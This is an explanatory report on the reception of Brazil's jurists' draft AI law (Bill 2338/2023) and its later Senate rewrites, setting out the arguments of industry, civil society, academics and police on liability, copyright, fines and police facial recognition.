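# How industry, civil society and academics received the Brazilian jurists' AI draft

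## What the jurists proposed and what became of the text

Bill 2338/2023 is a proposal for a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. Eighteen jurists, appointed by the president of the Senate in 2022, wrote the first version. They delivered their draft on 6 December that year, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it as a bill in May 2023. Business associations objected that it would burden companies. Digital-rights organisations supported it but wanted a ban on facial recognition by the police. Academics argued over how much it borrowed from the European Union and whether the European approach suits Brazil.

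The Senate rewrote the text several times in 2024 before passing it. All the versions carry the same number, so criticism of "Bill 2338" may be about a later version rather than the jurists' draft.

### Why the Senate turned to a commission

Both houses of Brazil's Congress must approve a bill. By early 2022 the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had passed Bill 21/2020, a short text of principles and guidelines by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck. Under its fault-based liability rule, someone harmed by an AI system would normally have to prove that the developer or operator had acted negligently or with intent. Critics found the bill too weak.

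When Bill 21/2020 reached the Senate, senators had already written two bills on the same subject. On 17 February 2022, Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a Commission of Jurists to draft a single bill to replace all three. In *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, which contains the resulting bill and his justification for it, Pacheco (2023) credits the idea for the commission to Senator Eduardo Gomes, who rewrote the commission's work in 2024.

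Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the legal scholar Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, responsible for the text. Pacheco describes the members as specialists in civil and digital law. They heard more than seventy experts from companies, government, universities and civil society, and sorted through 102 written submissions. They also asked the Senate's legislative advisers for a study of AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries.

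### What the draft contained

The draft gave some rights to everyone affected by an AI system, and added duties for companies and public bodies based on how risky the use was. It distinguished suppliers, who develop a system, from operators, who use one in their work.

Article 5 gives people the right to know in advance that they are dealing with an AI system, to ask for an explanation of its decision, to contest that decision and to have a human take part in it, as well as rights to non-discrimination and privacy. Article 8 requires the explanation to be free, to cover the main factors in the person's case, and to arrive within 15 days, extendable once by another 15. The rights to contest a decision (article 9) and to ask for human review (article 10) apply only where the decision has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person. Article 11 requires a human to make the final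 determination where a decision is hard to reverse or could endanger life.

All these rights apply whether or not a system appears on a list of dangerous uses. Listeners would have a right to information about a music service's recommendation engine, and to explanations on request, just as patients would with a hospital's diagnostic software.

The risk categories begin with article 13, which obliges the supplier of any AI system to assess and record its level of risk before release. *Excessive risk* is the category for uses that the draft prohibits or allows only under narrow conditions. Article 14 prohibits:

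- subliminal techniques that induce people to behave in ways harmful to their health or safety;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as those of age or disability, to the same end;
- universal scoring of citizens by public authorities, where it is illegitimate or disproportionate.

Article 15 allows police to use remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits, only under certain conditions.

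*High risk* covers uses that remain legal but carry extra duties. Article 17 lists fourteen of them, including hiring, education, credit, health, the courts, criminal investigation and border control. Article 18 lets the supervisory authority add new uses to either list. The test is loose, since a use needs to meet only one of nine criteria, one of which is that the system could negatively affect people's rights or their use of a service. But the authority must first consult the sector's regulator and the public, and analyse the likely effects of the change.

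For high-risk systems, article 20 requires documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests and measures against biased data. It also requires human supervisors who can override or stop the system. Articles 22 to 26 add an algorithmic impact assessment, which documents a system's risks to people's rights and the measures taken to reduce them. The assessors need technical, scientific and legal knowledge and must be functionally independent. They work through preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring, and repeat the assessment throughout the system's life. The authority receives the assessment, and its conclusions are made public, except for trade secrets. Updates must include some consultation of interested parties (article 25), and where harm could be irreversible, the assessors must weigh even incomplete or speculative evidence (article 24).

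These duties are ex ante regulation, meaning they apply before any harm has occurred. Article 27 covers liability after harm. Suppliers and operators of high-risk and excessive-risk systems are strictly liable, so victims don't have to prove fault, and each is liable to the extent of its part in the damage. For all other systems, the draft presumes fault and the company has to disprove it. Both rules are stricter for companies than the rule in Bill 21/2020. Article 28 allows some defences, such as proof that the victim or a third party alone caused the damage.

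The draft left the executive branch to choose a supervisor (article 32). Articles 33 and 34 made the chosen body the central authority but required it to coordinate with existing regulators in fields such as health or aviation. Article 36 capped fines at R$50 million per infraction and, for private companies, at 2% of their group's turnover in Brazil in the previous year. The 2% cap is the lower of the two when turnover is below R$2.5 billion, so a start-up that takes in R$5 million a year could pay at most R$100,000 per infraction. The authority could also suspend a system temporarily or permanently, which may be a worse threat to a company with one product. But it could set lighter requirements for small firms and start-ups (article 32) and let companies test new systems under supervision in a regulatory sandbox (article 38).

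Article 42 is a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated extraction of patterns from large collections of works. It would have let research institutions, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries mine works without infringing copyright, as long as this did not compete with the normal exploitation of the works or unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests. Its second paragraph extends the exception to other analytical uses in AI systems, provided that the works were accessed lawfully and were not communicated to the public. That paragraph is not limited to non-profit bodies, so a commercial developer could have tried to rely on it.

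The draft contained little on generative AI. ChatGPT had come out six days before the commission delivered its report. Suppliers of general-purpose systems had to cover the intended uses in their preliminary assessment, but the draft had no rules specific to models that produce text or images. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (Mendes and Kira, 2023), co-written by the commission's rapporteur, counted this among the gaps that a later version should fill.

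### A bank's credit score under the draft

If a bank buys a scoring model from a software firm and uses it to decide on personal loans, the firm is the supplier and the bank is the operator. A bank that built its own model would be both. Article 17 names credit rating, so the firm must classify the model as high risk in its preliminary assessment.

Before the first loan application, the firm and the bank need the documentation, logs and tests required by article 20. They also have to look for bias in the data. A postcode, for example, can stand in for race in a segregated city, and article 12 prohibits discrimination through apparently neutral criteria. The bank may still treat applicants differently for reasonable and legitimate reasons, which would presumably include a record of unpaid debts. Article 22 then requires an impact assessment from both suppliers and operators but does not divide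 the work between them, so the firm and the bank would have to do that in their contract or wait for the authority to regulate it.

Before a loan applicant signs anything, the bank must tell her that the decision is automated, what kinds of personal data go into it and what role the bank's staff play. If the bank refuses the loan, she can ask why. The bank then has 15 days, extendable to 30, to tell her which data it processed, where they came from and, when appropriate, how much weight each criterion had. If the answer shows a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, she can have the record corrected, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. The bank can avoid human review only by proving that it is impossible, and must then reconsider the case by some other effective means.

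If she lost the purchase of a flat because of the refusal, she could sue without proving that anyone was careless, but she would still have to show the loss and its connection to the score. It is less clear how much the draft would have changed here, because article 29 leaves consumer claims under the Consumer Defence Code, which already makes providers of defective services liable without fault. The new elements in her case are mainly the explanation, the human review and the work the bank had to do in advance. For a bank with R$10 billion in turnover, a fine of 2% would be R$200 million, but the draft would cap it at R$50 million per infraction.

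### The versions since 2023

From the start, commentators noted the draft's resemblance to the European Union's AI Act, which made the same broad division between prohibited and high-risk uses. But many people had worked on the text by the time the Senate voted.

- **May 2023.** Pacheco introduces the jurists' draft as Bill 2338/2023.
- **15 August 2023.** The Senate creates a temporary committee on AI (CTIA) to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report, according to the later report by Gomes, the committee's rapporteur.
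- **December 2023.** Senator Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut, presents a slimmer alternative. Mendes and Kira called it a setback, because it dropped the chapters on rights and governance as well as the impact assessments. Mendes was defending her own work, but the omissions are a matter of text.
- **24 April 2024.** Gomes presents his first rewrite. ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), a response from a technology-policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, bears the date 8 May and complains of the short time for comments.
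- **4 July 2024.** Gomes reads out another version in committee. An opinion by the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB) that faults the bill for "extreme complexity" analyses this text, not the jurists' draft.
- **28 November to 5 December 2024.** Gomes files further revisions, and the committee approves the last of them. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported nearly 200 amendments and a deal between the parties.
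- **10 December 2024.** The full Senate approves the rewritten bill and shelves Bill 21/2020, the text that had started the process. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record, has four senators voting against, so a later description of the vote as unanimous in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) is wrong.
- **17 March 2025.** The Senate sends the bill to the Chamber of Deputies.
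- **20 May 2025.** The Chamber sets up a special committee, according to a post by the company Brownpipe. Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) names Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and schedules hearings from June to September. The committee was still holding seminars on 24 November, when it met in Fortaleza, as Carneiro and Fernandes, in *Informação Técnica*, recorded.
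- **9 June 2026.** Hugo Motta, president of the Chamber, rules out a vote that week. As Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported, Ribeiro had not finished his report and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Any change by the Chamber sends the bill back there.
- **July 2026.** Congress puts the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).
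- **1 October 2026.** The bill is still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, as reported in Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, after the elections, according to Caldero (2026) in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. Caldero described it as requiring AI developers to pay rights holders, whereas the jurists had proposed an exception for data mining. Supervision was also unsettled in 2026. Jornal Empresas & Negócios reported in May that a separate bill from the executive, meant to accompany Bill 2338/2023, would create a national system for AI regulation and governance.

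## Industry: the draft would burden companies and slow innovation

The technology industry made most of its objections before the draft existed. In June 2022, six months before the jurists finished, they received *Considerações sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2022), a 21-page submission from Brasscom, the Brazilian association of information and communication technology companies. Brasscom assumed that Brazil would have some AI law and wanted one that left most uses of AI to the companies themselves.

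### Brasscom's proposal of 2022

Much of the submission concerns the timing of regulation. Brasscom argued that ex ante rules make a regulator decide how companies must behave before it knows what will go wrong. It said the regulator's own biases and interests can shape these rules, and that they tend to be rigid, rest on predictions instead of facts, and fit one sector while ignoring the others. Ex post rules come after a failure, so the regulator can study its causes and costs. Brasscom thought the danger was greater for AI because the technology was still developing and a bad early rule could stifle it.

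Ex post rules can exist only after someone has suffered harm, but Brasscom also recommended *responsive regulation*, which arranges regulation as a pyramid. Self-regulation forms the wide base and covers most situations. Companies write internal policies, follow codes of conduct and obtain certificates from independent bodies. The state steps in with warnings, fines and direct commands only when a case requires it, and the most intrusive measures sit at the narrow top. Brasscom pointed out that Anatel, the telecoms regulator, and ANEEL, the electricity regulator, already work this way.

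Both of those agencies can punish the companies they oversee, which gives the companies a reason to cooperate. Brasscom wanted an advisory council, with equal representation for government, business and civil society, instead of a central AI agency. Under that plan, it is hard to see who would have punished uncooperative companies in a field without its own regulator.

Brasscom wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems, with each company judging whether its own system was high-risk. The company would carry out an impact assessment that weighed the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefits, including the benefits lost by not using AI. If the risk remaining after safeguards was low enough, the system could fall outside the law. Brasscom also wanted regulators to compare AI with the human process it replaces instead of with perfection. This is probably its best argument, because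 a flawed system that does a life-saving task better than people do now is worth having, and a rule based only on the system's flaws could block it.

Brasscom feared a definition of AI so broad that it would cover nearly all modern software. It wanted the definition to include systems that learn from data and exclude those that follow coded rules. But it recommended the OECD's definition, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. That definition does not require learning, so a rule-based program could still qualify.

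Brasscom asked the commission for a full impact assessment, including an economic one. It wanted the jurists to identify the market failures they meant to correct and check whether their rules would create new ones.

The jurists took little of this advice. They listed the high-risk uses in advance, gave rights to people affected by any system and provided for a central authority. Their algorithmic impact assessment partly resembles Brasscom's, but companies could not keep it to themselves.

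### Reactions to the published draft

Senado Federal's *10ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) is the transcript of a hearing on 25 October 2023, when the bill was still the jurists' draft. Affonso Nina, Brasscom's president, told the senators that Brazil had missed several waves of technology in his 35 years in the industry and that generative AI was a chance to catch up. He said the law must not become a "handbrake" and thought the draft exaggerated the risks. He opposed a central agency because technology moves too fast for one, saying that in two years Congress would be discussing another agency for quantum computing. He added that the health regulator, Anvisa, already exists to deal with medicines developed with AI.

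Nina also warned that educational applications would have to pass a regulator's screening before reaching the market. This overstates the draft, under which suppliers classified their own systems and could release them without the authority's permission. However, education was on the high-risk list, which did carry extra duties.

Luciano Vieira de Araújo, a professor at the University of São Paulo, gave a more concrete example at the same hearing. His group had helped to set up a free course on public procurement law, with more than 25,000 students from 51% of Brazil's municipalities, and wanted to use AI to adapt it to each student's level. He expected the draft to treat this as high risk, with strict liability, and thought the volunteer teachers would probably give up. A student would still have had to prove a loss, so the risk may have been smaller than he feared. But his example is better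 evidence of a burden than the handbrake, because volunteers have no profits to pay for compliance. Araújo also criticised the rule that excused a company from human review only where review was impossible. He said engineers can often make review possible, but only by spending an unreasonable amount of money and time.

Thirteen days later the Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial (Coalition for Innovation and Responsibility in AI) published an open letter against speeding up the bill. Thirteen organisations, including associations of software and internet companies, signed it, as did the engineer Demi Getschko. Brasscom did not sign, although it shared most of the letter's views.

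According to the letter, the draft dates from before Brazilians had begun to use generative AI. The signatories say the first such platform and the jurists' report were a month apart. ChatGPT in fact came out only six days before the report, which helps their argument, since the commission had no time to respond. Gomes added rules on generative AI in 2024, but ABES (2024), the association of software companies, complained that they presumed every generative system to be high risk whatever its use.

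The coalition also wanted Brazil to wait, because the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, the G7 countries were working on common principles through the Hiroshima Process, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were preparing further AI standards. It argued that a company that met these standards should count as complying with the corresponding Brazilian rules. The G7 leaders had already announced their guiding principles and code of conduct in October, before the letter came out. The EU adopted its act in 2024, months before the Senate voted.

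By then the case for delay had changed. On 3 May 2024, twenty-four business bodies, including associations of shopping centres, private universities and payment companies, signed Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024) in response to Gomes's first rewrite. They argued that the lack of consensus in Brazil was not necessarily bad, since the country could learn from the effects of other countries' rules. The advice is sensible, but they did not say when Brazil would have learned enough.

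### Who should regulate

The coalition used aviation to argue for sectoral regulation. The civil aviation agency, ANAC, issued 2,584 resolutions and 1,514 ordinances between 2006 and 2023, and the signatories asked who would be better placed to regulate AI in aircraft. They wanted central principles, with detailed rules from each sector's regulator and no list of risk categories in the law. They recommended Bill 21/2020 as a starting point. Caroline Tauk, a federal judge who had helped write that bill, told the October hearing that the courts already had their own AI rules in a 2020 resolution of the National Council of Justice.

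The example works well for aviation, and the jurists would probably have agreed, since their draft required the central authority to coordinate with bodies like ANAC. It works less well for hiring, which was on the high-risk list but has no comparable agency, so a purely sectoral law would need someone else to write the rules for it.

The remaining dispute was over which body should prevail in a conflict. Gomes's first rewrite created a national system for AI regulation and governance, the SIA, with a larger role for sector regulators. Fórum Empresarial welcomed the system but objected that one authority still ranked above the others. It asked for a collegiate body in which no agency outranked another. This proposal would have protected the sector regulators' jurisdiction, but it did not specify how they would settle a disagreement.

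### Who should pay for harm

Brasscom had argued in 2022 for fault-based liability. It wrote that a system that learns can cause harm nobody foresaw, even when every company in the chain has done all it could. Strict liability would make companies pay for such accidents, and for errors outside their control, which would discourage investment. Brasscom did accept that courts might reverse the burden of proof in specific cases.

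The 2023 coalition went further and said that the draft's liability and penalty rules would make Brazil one of the strictest countries in the world. It cited an article about European companies' criticism of the EU's plans, a ranking of countries by AI investment and innovation, and a British policy paper that favours leaving liability to sector regulators. These sources do not establish the claim, because none of them compares the draft's liability rules with those of other countries.

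Digital-rights groups, by contrast, worried that the draft's liability rules did not protect victims enough. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) raised this doubt in a technical note on the original bill, written for the Rights in Network Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede), an alliance of more than 50 Brazilian digital-rights organisations. They still welcomed the rules as an improvement on Bill 21/2020. Brazil's Civil Code already imposes strict liability for activities that are inherently risky to others, and courts can decide case by case which activities qualify. The draft reserved strict liability for its two upper risk categories, which could have left some victims worse off than before.

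They also objected to making each company liable only for its own part in the damage. A victim might then have to work out who did what in a long chain of data providers, developers and users, which is difficult even for specialists.

Both sides argued from the fact that AI systems are hard to predict. Brasscom thought this made it unfair to hold a careful company liable for the harm its system causes. Azevedo and colleagues thought it unfair to make victims prove carelessness when even the system's developers may not fully understand it. Neither side was sure that Brazil needed a new regime. Fórum Empresarial also pointed to the strict liability in the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code, and concluded that existing law was enough. That position is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that strict liability would drive AI investment out of Brazil, since companies there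 already face it.

### What compliance would cost

Nobody appears to have measured what the bill would cost companies in Brazil. Brasscom asked for an impact assessment in 2022, the coalition did so in 2023 and the business forum in 2024, but none supplied its own estimate. The figures Nina gave the Senate were about the size of the opportunity: more than R$660 billion of investment in digital transformation from 2023 to 2026, about R$70 billion of it in AI. The demand for an official study was fair, since a legislature can commission one more credibly than a trade association can.

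In its statement of 2 December 2024, ABES wrote that 60% of European companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment and competitiveness, and that 55% of small and medium-sized firms call it their greatest challenge. These figures follow a sentence about the EU's AI Act, so a reader would naturally take them as companies' views of that law.

The two figures are about regulation in general, not the EU's AI Act. ABES linked to a September 2024 newspaper column by the lawyer Ronaldo Lemos. BusinessNow's *Cut regulation to improve investment, BusinessEurope tells EU* has almost the same pair of figures from a European business federation, where they cover regulation of every kind and the 55% refers to administrative burdens. The likely common source is the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*, the report by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, published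 in the same month as the column. The EU began to apply the AI Act only in 2025, so these companies could hardly have been describing its effects.

A May 2026 article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios puts the cost of compliance for a small or medium-sized European company with a high-risk system at between €50,000 and €500,000. But it attributes the range to unnamed industry surveys, and Brazilian companies would pay different wages and follow a different law.

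### Divisions within business

Some companies' representatives liked much of the draft. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a think tank within an international law firm, and more than 85 member companies help to fund it. In its January 2024 comments on the original bill, CIPL praised the risk-based approach, the regulatory sandbox, the codes of good practice and even the rights to transparency, explanation and redress, which other business groups thought would encourage lawsuits.

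CIPL still wanted changes. It thought a company should be able to rebut the risk category the law assigned to its system by showing that the particular use was safe, and that liability should fall mainly on whoever was closest to causing the harm. It also thought the draft's definition of AI could cover almost any software, even a sophisticated spreadsheet, because it included systems based on "logic and knowledge representation".

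Copyright divided business more sharply. The jurists had proposed an exception for text and data mining that a commercial AI developer might have been able to use. Pro-Música Brasil (2024), writing to the senators on 8 April on behalf of the music, audiovisual, publishing and news industries, demanded that any exception exclude commercial training, and that developers get permission before they train on protected works, pay for them and disclose what they use. The rights holders also wanted harsher liability rules than the jurists had written, with all AI developers strictly liable and always bearing the burden of proof.

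Gomes moved towards the rights holders' position. According to ABES, his late November 2024 text required developers to identify each work used in training, ruled out data mining for commercial purposes and included retroactive payment to rights holders. ABES said this would make using Brazilian data impractical and might force companies to make models unlearn what they had learned.

On 3 December, two days before the committee voted, the senators received Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024). Its co-signatories included ABES, the American Chamber of Commerce and several farming groups, among them the national association of garlic producers. They asked the committee to remove the copyright rules or, failing that, to declare training lawful unless a rights holder opted out, which is roughly the European arrangement. They argued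 that models trained on less Brazilian material would serve Brazilians less well.

That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the material should be free. A licence fee might reduce the amount of Brazilian text in a model, but it would also pay the people who wrote that text. The technology companies made this complaint about the Senate's rewrite. The jurists' draft had been much closer to what they wanted.

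### What the Senate conceded and what industry still wants

On other subjects, the rewrites moved towards industry's position. Fórum Empresarial saw improvements in the April 2024 rewrite, including a larger role for sector regulators, certification and self-regulation schemes, and more flexible criteria for high risk. It still opposed the liability rules, the new penalties and the amount of paperwork, and complained that the bill had grown from about 40 articles to 70. In December, ABES saw further progress in the late November text, but objected that it classed the recommendation and distribution of content on internet platforms as high risk. The committee removed that item before it voted.

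The version that the Senate approved on 10 December 2024 also dropped the jurists' special liability rules. It leaves compensation to the Consumer Defence Code and the Civil Code, much as the business forum had asked. Its new definition of AI is close to the OECD wording that CIPL had recommended. According to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, the approved text describes a machine-based system that infers from the data it receives how to generate results.

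Lobbying was probably a factor. Brasil de Fato blamed pressure from technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and resistance from right-wing parties, for an earlier failure to bring Gomes's report to a vote.

CNI wanted more from the Chamber of Deputies. Pastl Pontes (2025), in *Considerações competitividade e ecossistema*, an August presentation for the confederation, asked for a law that covers only high-risk and excessive-risk uses. The central authority would coordinate, while sector bodies would write and enforce technical rules that prevail over the general ones. CNI also wanted fewer impact assessments and lighter duties for off-the-shelf software and for AI built into products that other rules already cover. Its examples included driver-drowsiness detectors, automated factory vehicles and a weeding robot. It predicted higher costs and a flight of investment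 and skilled people, again without figures.

CNI's proposal would exempt every use below high risk. A weeding robot seems a good candidate for exemption, but the proposal would also exempt systems that deal directly with people. Under the jurists' draft, anyone affected by such a system could at least have asked for an explanation.

The fines still drew complaints in 2026. The May article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios calls the maximum of R$50 million a death sentence for a start-up, because a typical early funding round for a Brazilian AI company in 2024 raised between R$10 million and R$50 million. It argues that investors would take the risk into account even if the authority rarely imposed such a fine. However, the jurists' draft capped fines at 2% of turnover, which would have kept a start-up's fine far below R$50 million.

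## Civil society: support for the draft and the demand to ban police facial recognition

Digital-rights organisations asked for a ban on police facial recognition before the jurists had finished their draft. On 20 June 2022 the commission received *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais* (2022), an open letter dated 8 March from Coalizão Direitos na Rede (Rights in Network Coalition). The letter was part of the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take my face out of your sights"). Its signatories included the coalition, the consumer institute IDEC and the Centre for Studies on Security and Citizenship (CESeC), which has produced much of the Brazilian evidence on police facial recognition.

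The signatories objected partly to the technology's mistakes, citing the documentary *Coded Bias* for the claim that 98% of the matches British police systems had made to wanted people by 2018 were wrong. But their main argument would apply even to a system that made no mistakes. To find one wanted person, a camera has to scan everyone who walks past, and people who expect to be watched may stay away from a protest. The signatories thought better accuracy could even do more harm, because a system that recognised Black or transgender people more reliably would make them easier to track. They therefore asked for a permanent ban and rejected a moratorium.

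They also wanted governments to stop existing projects, offer redress to people whose rights the systems had violated, and publish the number of false matches. They wanted companies to stop supplying the technology to the police and development banks to stop paying for it.

Ten days later the coalition sent the jurists a longer submission about AI in general, which proposed banning facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2022). Of these five, the jurists prohibited only social scoring, and only by public authorities. They came closer to the coalition's position on copyright. The coalition wanted an exception for text and data mining, at least for research and innovation, and gave the example of an AI tool that detects Chagas disease in microscope images, whose developers could hardly have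 tracked down the owner of every photograph.

### Support for the draft, with additions

The coalition published a letter of support for the jurists' draft on 14 June 2023, although the draft did not ban police facial recognition. In the coalition's technical note, published in August, Azevedo and colleagues praised the draft for combining risk management with fundamental rights. They also welcomed its impact assessments, broader transparency and means of contesting a system's decisions. The coalition had good reason to prefer the draft despite objecting to parts of it, because Bill 21/2020 had not even required an impact assessment.

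The note asks for more transparency. Azevedo and colleagues thought developers used the complexity of their systems as an excuse for secrecy. They argued that auditors can often test whether a system is lawful without knowing how it reached a particular result. For example, auditors can check whether Black people are missing from the training data, or use bots to see whether a music service recommends fewer women. They said the information should also reach organisations that want to contest an algorithm used in public policy.

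The note identifies a gap in article 7, which gives people a right to information before they contract or use a system. Someone who walks past a police camera does neither, so the note proposes extending the right to anyone whose personal data the system processes.

The draft named environmental protection among its foundations but did not require companies to report on it. The coalition wanted them to publish how much energy and water their systems used, from design to disposal. Azevedo and colleagues mentioned a Google data centre planned in Uruguay that could use 7.6 million litres of water a day in summer, as much drinking water as 55,000 people use.

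Civil-society groups also complained that the commission had no Black or Indigenous jurists and took no account of regional representation. Ação Educativa's *A Importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), a note that more than thirty organisations signed, recalls this complaint but accepts that the public hearings partly solved the problem by bringing in a broader range of speakers. However, the speakers could only advise the commission, which did not take their advice on facial recognition. By August 2024 the signatories were also asking for civil-society seats in the regulatory system that Gomes had added to the bill.

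### What article 15 allowed

Article 15 of the jurists' draft covers the continuous use of remote biometric identification by the police in places open to the public. Under the text that Pacheco introduced, the police would have needed a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation connected with the prosecution of a particular person. Even then, they could have used it only:

- to prosecute crimes with a maximum prison sentence of more than two years;
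- to search for victims of crime or missing people;
- where someone was committing a crime at that moment (*flagrante*).

The draft required the federal law to guard against discrimination and to have an official review each match before the police acted on it. Congress had not passed such a law, so the draft would have prohibited this use of the cameras until it did. In practice, this was close to the moratorium the campaign had rejected.

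Azevedo and colleagues objected that article 15 made room for mass surveillance because the police could keep images of everyone indefinitely, in case they became useful one day. The worry was fair, since the draft set no time limit for storage. The federal law could have set one, however, because article 15 required that law's measures to be proportionate and strictly necessary.

Their next objection concerned crimes in progress. The Constitution lets the police arrest someone in the act without a judge's order, and the Code of Criminal Procedure lets any citizen do so. A judge can hardly authorise a search for a crime that nobody has yet committed. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that the provision would have been unconstitutional from the start. This seems too strong, because the draft required authorisation to use the cameras and did not limit the power of arrest. But they had found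 a real flaw, because either the judge would have to give a general authorisation in advance or the exception would be useless.

The coalition also thought that trained staff and human review would not be enough to prevent discrimination. It proposed banning biometric identification for public security in both live and recorded footage. This would have gone well beyond article 15, since detectives could not have run a murder suspect's face from a shop's security video through a database.

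### Predicting crime

Article 17 also classed two police uses of AI as high-risk, so both would have been legal. Item XI covered systems that estimate a person's risk of offending or reoffending, and item XII covered software that searches large data sets for unknown patterns in crimes.

Azevedo and colleagues argued that calling these uses high risk would legitimise them. They wanted the law to prohibit both, because a risk score judges people by their personality or background, whereas criminal law should punish them for what they have done. The data also come from past policing, so if the police have searched one neighbourhood more than others, they will have recorded more crime there, and the software may send them back. As evidence of bias, the note cites ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, an American system for predicting reoffending, which found that it treated Black defendants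 as more dangerous than they turned out to be.

The argument is persuasive for scores that affect someone's liberty. It is weaker for item XII, which could also cover software that links a series of burglaries or traces the proceeds of a fraud. The coalition's proposed ban made no exception for such uses.

Gomes accepted part of this demand. His April 2024 rewrite prohibited systems that assess people's personality or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit a crime.

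### The arrests of 2019

On 5 March 2019, at Salvador's carnival, police made what Brasil de Fato called Brazil's first arrest through facial recognition. The most widely quoted figure in the debate, that 90% of people arrested this way were Black, comes from the same year.

The original study is *Retratos da Violência*, by the Network of Security Observatories, a CESeC project. Its researchers counted 151 arrests in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba up to October 2019. According to Brasil de Fato, 51.7% were in Bahia and 37.1% in Rio. It says the count began in June, but other reports say March. According to The Rio Times' *Under growing criticism, facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil*, the researchers had information on race, or a picture of the person, in only 42 cases. Of those 42 people, 38 (90.5%) were Black.

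CESeC later raised its count of arrests in 2019 to 184 and still found that more than 90% were of Black people, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. But the centre's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, said there were many more arrests than his team could monitor.

Black and mixed-race people, whom Brazilian statistics usually count together as *negros*, made up about 56% of the population in 2021. The difference is large enough to be worrying even with a small sample. But the figure covers arrests, and many of these people may have been correctly identified. The Rio Times wrote that the police had arrested all 151 "without reason", which the other accounts do not support. If courts issue more warrants against Black people, even a perfectly accurate camera will lead to more arrests of them. The coalition would still object, because it regards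 the police databases as a product of racism, and better software would not solve that problem.

The note's evidence on accuracy is less direct. It cites the 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found more errors for Black people and women. But they tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, not software that finds a face in a police database.

The note also describes trials by the Welsh police at more than a dozen public events. At most of them, false matches far outnumbered the suspects identified. At one event, more than nine out of ten of the system's almost 2,500 alerts were for innocent people. Azevedo and colleagues took this account from a 2018 opinion article in The Washington Post, so it is second-hand and was already five years old when they cited it.

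### How an accurate system produces mostly false alerts

A system can produce a high share of false alerts without misidentifying most people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose cameras scan 100,000 people at a festival, 20 of whom are wanted. The system recognises 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else.

- Correct alerts: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- False alerts: 99,980 × 0.001 ≈ 100

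About 85% of the 118 alerts are false, although the system has misidentified only one innocent person in a thousand, because so few people in the crowd are wanted. If 200 were wanted, the same system would produce 180 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. The police can therefore learn little from a manufacturer's high accuracy figure about how many innocent people they will stop.

The proportions were similar at a 2019 street festival in Feira de Santana, Bahia. Brasil de Fato reported that the cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts, about 0.07%. The police served 18 warrants and made 15 arrests, so more than 96% of the alerts led to neither. Some of those alerts may have been correct, because the police can lose people in a crowd.

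### The police's case

Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), military police officers in Rio de Janeiro, argued for the technology with more recent figures. In *Reconhecimento Facial*, they studied the alerts in the city centre in 2024. They argue that the cameras save time and staff and make police stops more selective. They cite an earlier author who holds that security should prevail over privacy where the two conflict, because security serves the public interest. The cameras can also help to find missing people. An officer who stops the wrong person releases them as soon as the mistake is clear.

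| Result of the alert | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest on a warrant | 248 | 18.9% |
| Person not found | 753 | 57.3% |
| Wrong person | 106 | 8.1% |
| Person stopped, but no warrant found | 139 | 10.6% |
| Released because of election law | 8 | 0.6% |
| System error or missing image | 58 | 4.4% |

The 248 arrests were more than a third of the 699 warrants that the police served in the area that year, the highest total in a decade. This substantial result answers the open letter's complaint that nobody had shown any benefit. But we don't know how many of these people the police would have caught anyway. The police served an average of 603 warrants a year from 2016 to 2019, before they had the cameras there, and 451 without the cameras' help in 2024, so some of the 248 arrests may have replaced ordinary ones.

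The same figures also support the coalition. Of the 501 people the police stopped, 106 were the wrong person and 139 had no outstanding warrant, together nearly half. The larger size of the second group suggests that out-of-date records are at least as serious a problem as the software. The number of mistaken matches may be higher than 106, since nobody checked the identity of the 753 people the police did not find.

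Article 15 relied on an official to review each match. In Rio, an operator already validates a match before sending officers, but about one in five people stopped was still the wrong person. Human review alone does not seem to be a sufficient safeguard.

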